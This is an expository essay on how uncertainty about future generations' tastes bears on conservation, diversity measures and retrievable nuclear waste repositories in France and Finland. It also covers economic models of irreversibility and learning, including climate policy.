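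In the restaurant example, adding soup to a menu of fish and steak was worth nothing. Suppose the planner overlooked a third possibility, that the diner will be ill and want only soup, which would then be worth 15. Adding soup is now worth 15, which the planner could not have found by calculating with the original two tastes. The model can handle uncertainty among tastes that somebody has thought of, but it assigns no value to serving any others.

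Applying the model to later generations requires a further assumption, since the person who chooses the menu will not be the one who chooses from it. Horowitz distinguishes two ways of caring about later people. Some people want their successors to be well off by the successors' own standards. They should weigh options by what later people might want, and they have a good reason to leave money, which can buy most things, though not an extinct species. Other people want their successors to have particular things, such as wild rivers, and may see no benefit in leaving later people free to build a dam.

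### How much to conserve when tastes may change

In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (1998), Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal returned to a question they had addressed in a 1993 paper: how much of a natural resource the present generation should leave to successors who may value it more or less highly. Unlike the restaurant model, theirs covers an unlimited future and lets the planner leave any amount.

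They begin with a resource such as oil. There is a fixed stock, people benefit only by using it, and whatever they use is gone. At some unknown date, tastes will change once and for all. With probability q, the satisfaction from using any given amount will rise by a fraction α, and otherwise it will fall by a fraction β. On average, the change multiplies satisfaction by

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

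If Γ is 1, the planner should use the oil exactly as if tastes would never change. Γ is 1 if satisfaction is equally likely to rise or fall by 50%, or if it has a one in five chance of tripling and will otherwise halve. When the date of the change is known, the planner should use less oil at first if Γ is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

In a simplified version with two generations and 100 barrels of oil, the first generation should use 100/(1 + Γ) barrels, assuming that doubling a generation's oil always brings it the same gain and that the planner does not discount the future. If a 50% rise and a 50% fall are equally likely, Γ is 1 and the first generation should use 50 barrels. If the chance of a rise is 60%, Γ is 1.1 and it should use about 48. If the chance is 40%, Γ is 0.9 and it should use about 53.

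Beltratti and colleagues conclude that thinking later generations may care more about the environment is not enough: "we have to believe that on average they will do so." This is too strong as a general rule. In the economists' valley example, an even chance of a high or a low value was enough to justify waiting, because people who do not want a valley can build on it. Later people in the oil model have no such alternative. Multiplying their satisfaction by a constant does not change the best way to use up the remaining oil, so there is no quasi-option value, because finding out their tastes would not change what they do.

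Their second model gives later people a choice. The resource is now more like a forest, which people can enjoy while it stands or irreversibly cut down for timber. Tastes for the standing forest may rise or fall, while the benefit from timber stays the same.

Suppose the right size for the forest would be 100 hectares if tastes never changed, and that the benefit of one more hectare is inversely proportional to the forest's size. People who care 50% more would then want 150 hectares, and people who care 50% less would want 50. Before anyone knows how tastes will change, the right amount to keep is between 50 and 150 hectares, below 100 if the chance that people will care more is small and above 100 if that chance is large. The planner may start cutting before tastes change because a sudden glut of timber is worth less than the same amount spread over many years.

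Beltratti and colleagues could not determine the result in this second model when the possible rise and fall balance. They suspected that the option to cut the forest for timber if it loses its appeal is a reason to keep more of it, just as the option to build is a reason to keep more of the valley, but they had no proof.

Both models also assume that how much people enjoy the environment does not depend on what else they consume. But people with cars may get more out of a distant forest than people without them. If there is such an interaction, how much to conserve depends not only on whether successors are expected to care more, but also on how impatient the society is, how easily it can shift consumption over time, how quickly the environment regenerates, the environment's initial state, and how soon tastes will change.

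### Richer descendants

Later people may be willing to pay more for nature even if their tastes stay the same, because they may be richer. Economists usually treat their wealth as a reason to do less for them. The standard discount rate is

discount rate = δ + g × η,

where δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is the growth of income per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With δ and g at 2% a year and η at 2, the rate is 6%, and a dollar's worth of consumption a century from now is worth about 0.3 cents today.

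Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, accept this for ordinary consumption but not for amenities such as wilderness. They imagine that people in the far future would give up dozens of times as many televisions or dishwashers for a real wilderness experience as people would today. In their simplest case, the satisfaction from the amenity is added to the satisfaction from consumption. The amount people will pay for the amenity then rises fast enough over time to cancel the growth term, which leaves a discount rate of 2%. If people today would pay a dollar for the amenity, providing it a century from now is worth about 14 cents instead of 0.3 cents.

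However, this requires willingness to pay to rise by 2% for every 1% rise in income. Summers and Zeckhauser rely on the casual observation that rich societies care more about health and the environment. Horowitz cites a review of surveys on environmental goods in which the figure was mostly 0.2% to 0.3%, and almost never above 1%. At 0.3%, the amenity is worth about half a cent today. The surveys compared richer and poorer people at the same time, so they could miss a change that happens when a whole society gets richer. Horowitz found only indirect evidence of how willingness to pay changes over time. Rising incomes are therefore a reason to expect later people to pay more for nature, but the increase is probably much smaller than the simplest case implies.

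Summers and Zeckhauser also doubt that discounting captures how much people care about their distant descendants. They imagine two comets, either of which would destroy all sentient life if it hit the Earth. One has a 1% chance of hitting in 100 years, and the other has a 10% chance of hitting in 400 years. The government has one missile and must use it now. A planner who discounts at more than about 0.8% a year would stop the earlier comet, but Summers and Zeckhauser would stop the later one and expect most readers to agree. If the earlier comet hit, it would also prevent an extra 300 years of human life, but they doubt that this makes up for a tenfold difference in risk. If they are right, the wants of people 400 years from now deserve almost as much weight as those of people 100 years from now, even though the later wants are harder to guess.

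### Which varieties count

A planner who cannot list future tastes might try to leave as much variety as possible. The simplest way to measure variety is to count the options. The economists Pattanaik and Xu proved in 1990 that counting is the only way of ranking menus that meets three conditions: all menus with one option are equally good, since none offers a choice; two options are better than one; and adding the same new option to two menus never changes which is better.

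The result is hard to accept, even though the conditions sound harmless, because a choice between two nearly identical valleys counts for as much as a choice between a valley and a coral reef. Counting options also assumes something about people's tastes. The person in Dekel and colleagues' example who always preferred longer menus was counting dishes, and behaved like someone who expected to love exactly one of them and gave each the same weight. A planner who counts valleys makes the same assumption about later people's tastes.

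The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992 to measure diversity by how different things are. An item adds to a collection according to its distance from the most similar item already there. If d is that distance and D is the diversity of a collection S, then

D(S) = max [D(S without i) + d(i, S without i)], taking the maximum over the items i in S.

The diversity of a collection with a single item can be set at zero. Suppose two valleys are 1 unit apart and a marsh is 9 units from each of them. The two valleys together have a diversity of 1, a valley and the marsh have 9, and all three have 10. If the first valley and the marsh are already safe, preserving the second valley adds only 1, but a planner who counted sites would value it as much as the marsh.

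The planner still has to decide which differences to measure. In the next table, the valleys look alike but have different plants and insects. The marsh shares many of its species with the northern valley. The planner can afford to preserve only two of the three sites.

| Sites preserved | Number of sites | Difference in scenery | Difference in species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valleys | 2 | 1 | 9 |
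| Northern valley and marsh | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Southern valley and marsh | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Counting gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. A planner who measures scenery should keep the marsh and either valley, while one who measures species should keep both valleys. More careful surveys will not settle this, because the planner would still have to judge how much scenery matters compared with species even if every number in the table were exactly right. Combining the two measures requires the same judgment, since somebody must choose how much weight each gets.

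Valuing options only for how different they are can also mean adding things that nobody would want. A toxic waste dump is very unlike a valley or a marsh, so adding one could increase diversity more than preserving another valley would. In Kreps's formula, the dump adds no value unless it is the best option for some possible taste.

Measures of difference are more useful as a substitute for a list of tastes. Two places that look alike will probably please the same people, so a planner who expects later people to disagree about scenery should keep places that look different. But the planner still needs at least a rough idea of what later people might disagree about. A planner who expected them to care about medicines would instead compare the chemistry of the plants in each place.

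Deciding whether a dam reduces the number of options requires a judgment about what people might want. Flooding the valley ends hiking there but makes sailing and irrigation possible. A thousand places to pitch a tent can count as a thousand options or as one, depending on how finely the planner divides them. Later people may also come to like whatever they inherit, so what the planner leaves them can affect which options they value. The planner has to ask who might want each option, and how much, except with things that nearly everyone will need, such as clean water.

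## Duties to people with unknown values, and the case of retrievable nuclear waste

The philosopher Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that not knowing what later people will value is a reason to do less for them. He thought that people owe duties of this kind only to members of their own moral community. Living people can form such a community through agreements or sympathy, but nobody can make an agreement with someone born 500 years later. Future people therefore belong only if the present generation's idea of a good life would also be good for them, given what they are like and how they live.

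The further away future people are, the harder it is to know what would be good for them. Grandparents have a fair idea of what would be good for their grandchildren, but nobody has much idea how people will live in the year 3000, or whether they will share any present conception of a good life. Golding concluded that duties to remote generations are doubtful, and suggested that if there is any such duty, it may be a duty not to plan for them.

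Leaving later people a choice usually takes deliberate effort. A government that never thinks about the year 3000 will still flood valleys and bury waste, which can limit the options of people living then.

*Justice and Future Generations*, a philosophy paper that discusses Golding only in passing, objects that his account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". If duties depend on shared ideals, a warlike society would have duties to warlike descendants but could poison the water of peaceful ones without breaching any duty to them.

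### Needs that anyone can foresee

Richard and Val Routley replied to this kind of scepticism in *Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future* (1978). They compared nuclear waste to a parcel of toxic, explosive gas that somebody sends on a long bus journey in a container that may not last the trip. The sender doesn't know who will be on the bus when the container leaks, or what they will be like. But the gas will hurt them whatever their tastes, so the sender is wrong to put it on board. The sender can't excuse this by saying that the bus might crash first, or that the passengers might discover an antidote on the way.

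This answer is convincing on whether to poison people, but Golding's doubts still apply to things whose worth depends on taste, such as a wild valley.

A critic writing in Resources (1974), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, thought that people can foresee values as well as needs. The critic believed that the founders of the American national parks anticipated what their successors would want, and that the framers of the US Constitution did too when they protected freedom of speech and religion. These are fair examples, but the critic chose successes. The Constitution also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. In 1790, the framers could not have told anyone which of its provisions later Americans would treasure and which they would be ashamed of.

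### Opportunities instead of particular goods

If nobody can predict what later people will enjoy, perhaps the present generation owes them the means to pursue whatever they turn out to want. The political philosopher Brian Barry took this view in *Intergenerational Justice in Energy Policy* (1983). A generation that burns the most accessible oil makes life harder for its successors. Barry argued that it should compensate them with better technology and more capital so that their productive opportunities are no worse, and that they are responsible for what they do with those opportunities.

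*Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page, 1982) contrasts this opportunity-based approach with the economists' practice of adding up each generation's well-being and discounting that of later generations. Economists defend discounting as necessary for efficiency, which Page distinguished from justice. There is also a practical reason to think in terms of opportunities, since the present generation cannot make people in 2200 happy but has some control over whether they inherit fertile soil.

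The economist Robert Solow made the duty still more general in a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*. He thought that people should leave their successors the capacity to be as well off as they are, but need not leave them any particular thing. In a later lecture, *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, published in *Resources*, he described sustainability as a duty to preserve productive capacity indefinitely. A society can use up its copper, for example, if it leaves something equally useful in its place.

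It is difficult to decide what counts as an equal replacement. Suppose a generation inherits factories worth 60 and a wild valley worth 40, at today's prices. It floods the valley and adds new factories worth 40, so it still passes on 100. If later people value wild valleys three times as highly, the original inheritance would have been worth 180 to them. If they have no interest in valleys, it would have been worth only 60, and they gain from the exchange. The prices that make the exchange look equal come from the tastes of people alive today, so the rule still relies on a prediction about later people's tastes.

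Solow made an exception for unique things such as Yosemite, which he thought it made sense to preserve for their own sake. The exception is reasonable, but it means that capacity isn't all that matters, and somebody has to decide which things are unique enough to qualify.

Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer, relied less on prices. Her *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) proposed that each generation conserve options, environmental quality, and fair access to what it inherited. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) explains that conserving options means protecting the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later people can solve their own problems and satisfy their own values. They are entitled to diversity comparable to what earlier generations enjoyed.

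Weiss wanted principles that would not require one generation to predict the values of another, a requirement that directly answers Golding. The principle allows a generation to use things up, as long as it does not "unduly" restrict options, and a generation can meet it partly by inventing substitutes.

Weiss and Solow would disagree about some dams. Both could accept a dam that floods one of fifty similar valleys, because diversity would stay much the same. If the valley is the last of its kind, the new factories may satisfy Solow's general rule but do little for diversity. Weiss's principle therefore better protects rare things that are cheap today. It is also vaguer, because "comparable diversity" depends on which differences count.

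### Tastes that depend on what people inherit

All these proposals treat later people's values as a fact that the present generation doesn't know. But what people value depends partly on what they grow up with. Martin Krieger raised this problem in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (*Science*, 1973). Officials in Los Angeles County had put artificial trees along a road where a new culvert left only 11 to 18 inches of soil, too little for real ones. Vandals tore down several of the trees, and the county stopped installing them.

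Krieger thought there was very little wrong with plastic trees. He argued that people learn to want rare environments, and that advertising and public policy could teach them to want environments that are cheaper to provide. Money that would have preserved wilderness for a few visitors could then help the poor.

In the original dam example, flooding the valley at once was worth 65 and waiting was worth 80, given an even chance that people would treasure the valley. Now suppose people can come to treasure it only if it still exists, so nobody in the flooded future will miss it. Both values stay the same, because the calculation compares how well off people would be in each future, regardless of whether anyone complains about the flood. A government that counted complaints would find none, and could wrongly conclude that flooding had left nobody worse off.

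But suppose that growing up beside the reservoir makes people love it, so that it is worth 85 to them instead of 60. Flooding is then worth 90, which is better than waiting. This is a simple version of Krieger's proposal, and anyone who cares only about how satisfied people are has no reason to reject it. The weak point is the figure of 85, because nobody can observe whether one person's love of reservoirs is as strong as another person's love of valleys when neither has known both. A government that wants to build the dam also has an incentive to assume that the two are equally strong.

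People who lose an option may be worse off even if they never notice its absence. If a society forgot how to make a vaccine, children would die of the disease even if their parents thought such deaths were normal. Those parents would want the vaccine if they knew about it. One test of whether people have lost something is therefore what they would choose if they had experienced both alternatives. People who would still prefer reservoirs after experiencing both reservoirs and wild valleys have lost nothing by their own standards.

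The test works well for vaccines, but it often fails for tastes, because the experience changes the person who is choosing. Someone who grows up in forests and then moves to the city may always prefer forests, and someone who moves the other way may always prefer the city. The passenger pigeon is probably such a case, and no neutral judge can say whether people who knew the pigeons or people who never saw one are right about their worth.

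Even then, it matters who shaped the taste. Imagine a guardian who spends a child's inheritance and brings the child up to want very little. The child may be perfectly content, but nobody would accept this contentment as proof that the guardian had behaved well. A generation that profits from clearing a forest and also teaches its children to prefer plastic trees is in much the same position. (Krieger would point out that teaching children to love wilderness shapes their tastes too.)

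However, people aren't wronged merely because they lack an option. Earlier people could have created countless songs and languages that they didn't, and nobody blames them for it. A complaint needs something more, such as damage to people's health, or someone's destruction, for their own benefit, of something those people would probably have valued.

### Keeping buried waste within reach

Most of these arguments apply to radioactive waste. *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983) called its disposal "a paradigm of an intergenerational moral problem". People today use the electricity, and the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The usual plan is to bury it several hundred metres underground in stable rock and seal the tunnels. Later people might want to retrieve it because the repository has a fault, they have found a better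 treatment, or they want the usable uranium and plutonium in spent reactor fuel.

In the late 1980s Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste, then known as KASAM, proposed the principle that a repository should not need later people to monitor or repair it, but should not make monitoring or repair impossible. The council wanted to spare later people the work while leaving them free to judge for themselves, perhaps with better knowledge. Sweden did not turn the principle into a legal duty to keep waste retrievable, but its regulations require the developer to analyse how any measure that makes retrieval easier would affect safety.

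The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, defined two terms in a 2001 report and a project that ran from 2007 to 2011. Reversibility is the ability to reconsider or reverse decisions while a repository is being developed, and retrievability is the ability to get the waste out after burial. A government can have reversibility without much retrievability. For instance, it might stop building new tunnels and leave the full ones alone.

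Retrievability also comes in degrees. The agency's project described a scale that runs from a package in an ordinary store, through an open disposal cell, a sealed cell, a sealed group of cells and a closed repository, to a distant future in which the packages have decayed. At each stage, retrieval becomes slower and more expensive, while safety depends less on anyone looking after the site. Even a closed repository is not strictly irreversible, since miners could dig down to it. What matters in practice is how much retrieval would cost later people, and those who build the repository partly control that.

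### The French requirement

France has written reversibility into law in unusual detail. The term originally meant that buried waste could be removed easily. According to Global Chance (2024), a French group critical of nuclear policy, successive governments and laws kept that condition as the project moved from a research laboratory to a planned repository. nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026) traces the project to a 1991 law on waste research. In 2006, parliament chose deep disposal with a reversibility period of at least 100 years. The decree that authorises the repository can set a longer period.

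A 2016 law broadened the meaning of reversibility. Successive generations must be able either to continue building and operating the repository or to reassess earlier choices and change course. The developer must therefore build in stages, allow for design changes and keep the waste packages removable for a period consistent with the plan for closing the site. The authorities must review how this is working at least every five years.

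The repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres underground near the village of Bure in eastern France and would take about 83,000 cubic metres of waste from 2050. It would start with a pilot phase, during which all packages must remain easy to retrieve and the operator must practise retrieving some. According to ANCCLI (2026), the association of French local committees that monitor nuclear sites, the waste agency, Andra, then reports on the pilot phase, an independent scientific commission and the safety regulator give their opinions, and parliament's science office assesses the results. The government then presents a bill that adapts the conditions for reversibility, and the regulator can authorise full operation only afterwards. ANCCLI (2025) notes that no other French nuclear installation needs a further decision by parliament to continue after the government has authorised it.

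This is close to the best option in the valley calculation, because a small commitment comes first and the larger one has to wait for the results. IGEDD, the French environment ministry's inspectorate, describes the gradual construction as a deliberate way to leave room for changes.

Cigéo had passed several stages by autumn 2026 but did not yet have permission to start. The safety regulator gave its opinion in November 2025. According to an Assemblée nationale record, one of the regulator's commissioners told a parliamentary hearing that the application was good enough for a public inquiry but that Andra would have to supply more evidence later. The inquiry ran from May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions. *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the inquiry commission then supported the project, with reservations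 about parliamentary oversight and reversibility.

The commission wanted parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). The commission's opinion does not authorise construction, which requires a government decree. The official cost estimate for Cigéo has reached €33.36 billion, though most of that would be needed even without a reversibility requirement.

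### Finland's permanent repository

Finland is closer to burying its waste and puts less weight on being able to retrieve it. Its 1999 safety rules required canisters to stay retrievable, but the government dropped this requirement when it replaced the rules with a decree in 2008. On 22 October 2026 it granted the waste company Posiva a licence to operate a spent fuel repository on the island of Olkiluoto, the first such licence in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that the site can hold 6,500 tonnes of uranium from the country's five reactors.

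Posiva will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them permanently in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down. EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reports that Posiva cannot begin until it completes its tests and the regulator approves them, and that nobody has set an opening date.

Finland has kept some options open. Posiva applied for a licence that would run until the end of 2070, and Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator proposed a safety assessment within the first ten years. If the assessment revealed a serious fault, the authorities could stop any more fuel from being buried. Digging out the canisters already underground would be possible but expensive.

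French and Finnish policies on retrievability are the reverse of what one would expect from the value of the buried material. France reprocesses most of its spent fuel, so the high-level waste it plans to bury has already lost most of its usable uranium and plutonium. Finland will bury its spent fuel without reprocessing it, so it would have the stronger case for retrievability if the main reason were that later people might want the fuel for energy.

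### What it costs to keep a repository open

The most serious objection is that an open repository is less safe than a sealed one. Once a repository is sealed, rock and clay isolate the waste without anyone's help. While it is open, air and moisture can enter, tunnel supports deteriorate, and workers are at risk from fires and rockfalls. Easy access would also help a thief or a hostile government that wanted plutonium.

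An open repository depends on the society that maintains it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that war, bankruptcy or neglect will leave the site abandoned before anyone can seal it. The chance of abandonment is then about 9.5% over 100 years and 26% over 300 years. If abandonment would do as much harm as a successful retrieval would do good, staying open for a century is worthwhile only if there is more than a 9.5% chance that later people will need to retrieve the waste and could not do so from a sealed site. These figures are invented and ignore running costs, but they show why the case for staying open weakens with time unless the chance of a useful retrieval also grows.

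Some real cases support making waste retrievable, and others count against it. Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 containers of radioactive waste into Asse, a former salt mine, without designing the storage for retrieval. Brine has been leaking in since 1988, and in 2013 the German parliament passed a law to have the waste removed. Removal will be slow and very expensive, so planning for retrieval at the start would have helped a great deal.

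StocaMine, a French store for toxic chemical waste in a former potash mine, shows the risk of relying on plans to retrieve buried waste. It opened in 1999 with a promise that the waste could be removed later. Deliveries ended after a fire in 2002, by which time the mine had received about 44,000 tonnes. The state later removed about 2,000 tonnes, mostly waste containing mercury, and decided to seal in the rest, partly because the shifting rock made removal dangerous. A promise to keep waste retrievable is unlikely to be kept unless someone maintains the tunnels and sets aside money for removal.

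Keeping a repository open also burdens later people, who must pay for ventilation and guards, train specialists for a facility they did not ask for, and keep deciding whether to close it. Defenders can answer that people who dislike the burden are free to seal the site. That answer works as long as those people still have the money and skill to do it, which is why KASAM insisted that a repository should not depend on later maintenance. The present generation could also set aside money so that later people can choose whether to close the site without having to pay for closing it.

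The French rule protects the choices of the next few generations, whose values are the easiest to predict. Its hundred years are a thousandth of the first 100,000 years for which the waste will be dangerous. People in the year 5000 will have no more say over a French repository than over a Finnish one, and it is easy to guess that they will want it not to leak. The next few generations are more likely to retrieve the waste because of a technical fault than because of a change in values. So the strongest argument for the rule is that engineers may be wrong about the rock or the waste packages, and will learn more while the repository is being filled.

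French law limits this caution. Reversibility must not compromise safety, and the regulator judges the project over its whole life, including after closure. The law also allows work to proceed without certainty about what later people will want, since requiring that certainty would leave the waste in surface stores indefinitely. Andra expects filling Cigéo to take about a century, so the 100-year minimum may add little to the time some tunnels would have stayed open anyway.

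However, there is no matching upper limit on how long Cigéo can stay open. Only a new law can authorise its final closure, so it will stay open by default if parliament cannot agree or has more urgent business.

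## When the prospect of learning is a reason to act now

A government that put off deciding about the valley left it wild, so waiting was also the cautious choice. Many other precautions require action. A town must build a flood wall before the flood, and any delay leaves people exposed. In such cases, expecting to learn more can be a reason to delay protection or to start it early, and sometimes it makes no difference.

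### Protection bought early or late

Suppose a town has a one-half chance of suffering a harm of 10. Protection costs 4, which the town cannot recover, and it averts the whole harm if the town buys it now. If the town waits, it will learn whether the harm is coming, but protection bought then averts only a share r of it.

Buying now costs 4, while never buying costs 5 on average. A town that waits pays nothing if the news is good. If the news is bad, it pays 4 and still suffers the part of the harm that late protection cannot avert, which is 10(1 − r). The expected cost of waiting is therefore

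½ × [4 + 10(1 − r)] = 7 − 5r,

and this is below 4 only if r is above 0.6.

| Share of the harm that late protection averts | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 4 | Either |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | Protect now |
| 0.4 or less | 5 | Protect now |

In the last row, late protection costs at least as much as it saves, so buying it would be no better for the town than accepting the harm.

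If no news were coming, the town would buy protection at once, because 4 is less than 5. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to delay when late protection averts 80% of the harm. When late protection averts 40% or less, learning makes no difference, because the news comes too late to be useful.

The likelihood of the harm matters as well as its average size. A 5% chance of losing 100 is also an average loss of 5, but waiting is better if late protection averts more than 24% of the harm, because protection bought now would almost certainly be unnecessary. If the chance of losing 100 is 50%, waiting is better only if late protection averts more than 96% of the harm.

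The prospect of learning can also be a reason to act now. In their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann discuss lakes polluted by sewage, where doing nothing is the irreversible choice. Trout may never return after the pollution stops, because a less desirable species has replaced them. Suppose continued pollution has a 50% chance of destroying trout worth 10. Treating the sewage would cost 6, nearly all of it in running costs due after a study has shown whether the trout are at risk.

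Without the study, treatment is not worth starting, because 6 is more than the expected loss of 5. With the study on its way, the authority can start treatment now and stop if the trout turn out to be safe. This has an expected cost of 3, so the authority should start treatment, but only because it expects to learn more.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general way to tell which direction learning favours. A decision-maker chooses an amount x₁ now, receives some news about an unknown Z, and then chooses x₂ from whatever x₁ has left open. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for their beliefs about Z after the news, and let U be the value of the outcome. The best expected result they can then get is

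J(x₁, ξ) = max E[U(x₁, x₂, Z)], taking the maximum over the available x₂ and the expected value under the beliefs ξ.

Let J₁ be the slope of J with respect to x₁, which measures how much the decision-maker would gain, given those beliefs, from having chosen slightly more x₁. Epstein's theorem has three cases:

- If J₁ is convex in ξ, better information makes the best x₁ larger, or leaves it unchanged.
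- If J₁ is concave in ξ, better information makes the best x₁ smaller, or leaves it unchanged.
- If J₁ is neither, better information can push x₁ either way, depending on what the news is like.

Better information spreads out the beliefs someone might hold after learning it. For example, someone with a credence of 0.5 today will have a credence of 0 or 1 after receiving perfect information. The average of a convex function over these possible later beliefs is at least its value at the original belief, and the average of a concave function is at most that value.

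In the economists' valley example, let ξ be the chance that the valley is worth 10. Preserving the valley now will later be worth max(0, 10ξ − 6) more than developing it now, and this function is convex in ξ. Without news, ξ stays at 0.5 and the function is 0, but with perfect news its average is 2, which is more than the early payoff of 1 lost by preserving. The same formula applies to the lake, with ξ as the chance that the trout are at risk.

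The town's formula, by contrast, is concave. If late protection averts 80% of the harm, having already bought protection is worth min(10ξ, 4 + 2ξ). Without news, this is 5, so protection is worth buying at its price of 4. With perfect news, it will be either 6 or 0, averaging 3, which is less than the price, so the town should wait.

These examples are all-or-nothing choices, for which Epstein proved a simpler result: more information never makes a completely irreversible act more attractive. Flooding a valley is such an act, but so is building a flood wall with money that nobody can recover. The result supports caution only when the irreversible act is the dangerous one.

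Choices of degree are harder to analyze. Epstein first considered a planner who can pave over some farmland for highways now and more later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The planner will pave less now if better information is coming, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have expected. But in this model, today's highways affect later benefits only by limiting how much farmland the planner can keep.

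Epstein's savings model has no such separation. A person with a fixed amount of money spends some now and invests the rest, at an uncertain return, to spend later. Spending is irreversible and leaves fewer choices. Even so, whether the prospect of news about the return is a reason to save more at first depends on the person's relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), the same measure as η in the discount rate for richer descendants. When γ is 1, doubling their spending halves the value of another dollar, and when γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

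Suppose the person starts with 100, earns nothing on savings in the first period, and does not discount the future. In the second period, investments will either quadruple or fall to a quarter of their value, with equal probability. If γ is 0.5, the person should save 72 at first when no news is coming, and 74 when they will learn the return before investing. If γ is 2, they should save 71 without news and 70 with it. If γ is 1, news makes no difference.

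Both people want to have more money when they can use it well. But good information also makes the future better on average, so they have less need to sacrifice for it today. The second effect is the stronger of the two when γ is above 1.

### Prudence and risk aversion

Asbestos and greenhouse gases do more harm as exposure builds up, so using them today makes later people worse off as well as limiting their choices. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a society that benefits from such a substance in two periods and suffers the damage in the second. Total damage is proportional to the amount used in the second period plus what remains from the first. Before the second period begins, scientists report on how harmful the substance is.

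The question is whether the prospect of a better report should make society use less of the substance now. Gollier and colleagues found that the answer depends on two properties of the function v, which gives the value of consumption in the second period. One is absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and the other is absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″. Prudence measures how strongly people want to save more when their future income becomes riskier. Better information calls for more prevention today if

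P ≥ 2A,

meaning that prudence is at least twice risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, A is γ divided by consumption and P is γ + 1 divided by consumption, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. When γ is above 1, better information calls for less prevention today, unless some further irreversibility outweighs this.

The intuition is similar to the savings example. A society that will learn how harmful the substance is can use it more sensibly, which makes it richer on average and reduces the need for sacrifice now. But it will also react more strongly to what it learns, using a lot if the news is good and very little if it is bad. This makes its future more variable as seen from today, and prudent people prepare for that by using less now. Risk aversion determines how strong the first effect is, and prudence determines how strong the second is.

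The condition determines whether better information calls for more or less prevention only when the utility function belongs to a family that includes constant relative risk aversion, when the risk is small, or when the risk has only two possible sizes. For any other utility function, better information calls for more prevention with some risks and less with others.

It is unclear whether real people meet the condition. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that γ would have to be about 30 to explain the high returns on shares. The example of richer descendants assumed a value of 2. If γ is 2, the prospect of better science is a reason to do less now in this model.

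The argument so far assumes that society can cut its later use by as much as it wants. In practice, it cannot use less than nothing, so it may be unable to undo the build-up from the first period. Gollier and colleagues prove that this limit strengthens the case for prevention when P ≥ 2A. In their simulations, a unit of the substance does either 0.8 or 1.15 units of damage, with equal odds, and the report can shift those odds to as much as 70:30. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of the best report reduces first-period use from 10 to 4, and the limit reduces it further, to less than 2. With γ at 1, a report has no effect unless it is good enough for the limit to matter, in which case it reduces first-period use. With γ at 2, the two effects conflict, and a better report sometimes raises first-period use and sometimes lowers it.

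Some of the economists who developed the irreversibility effect think these results make it look too fragile. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary. The condition guarantees the effect for every kind of news, but even when it fails, the effect may still hold for the particular news a government expects. This is correct, but it doesn't help in the simplest case with γ above 1, where Epstein's theorem guarantees the opposite result.

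Narain and colleagues also define the effect more broadly, as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility, which need not be the smallest investment. For example, a bakery might have to order ovens now but be able to hire bakers later, when it knows the price of bread. If bakers cannot make more bread without more ovens, the bakery needs spare ovens to respond to a high price.

They think the true exceptions are special cases that probably don't matter in practice. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by Resources for the Future, finds that the effect does not hold when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In the standard model, γ also measures that reluctance, and values of γ above 1 are common in economics.

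### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that learns in 30 years that warming is worse than expected cannot simply undo its earlier emissions. This favours cutting emissions early. But a power company that scraps a working coal plant cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between these two kinds of irreversibility.

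In Kolstad's models, pollution never decays and society learns about the damage between one period and the next. If money spent on cutting emissions is recoverable, faster learning means emissions should be lower now, as in the valley. If some of that money is not recoverable, the effect can go either way, depending on whether the irreversibility of the pollution or of the spending is stronger, which is an empirical question.

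The prospect of learning can favour smaller emissions cuts now, even when abatement spending is not the problem. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot be used to determine whether learning favours more or less abatement now. The irreversibility in their model is that emissions cannot be negative. When they added uncertainty and learning to an existing climate model, the prospect of better information favoured less abatement now under most of the assumptions they tried.

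The limit on emissions may not matter much, because it affects today's decision only if later people might want to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) likewise found that irreversible warming adds value to early action as long as there is some chance of reaching that limit. In *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* (2008), Lange and Treich conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today.

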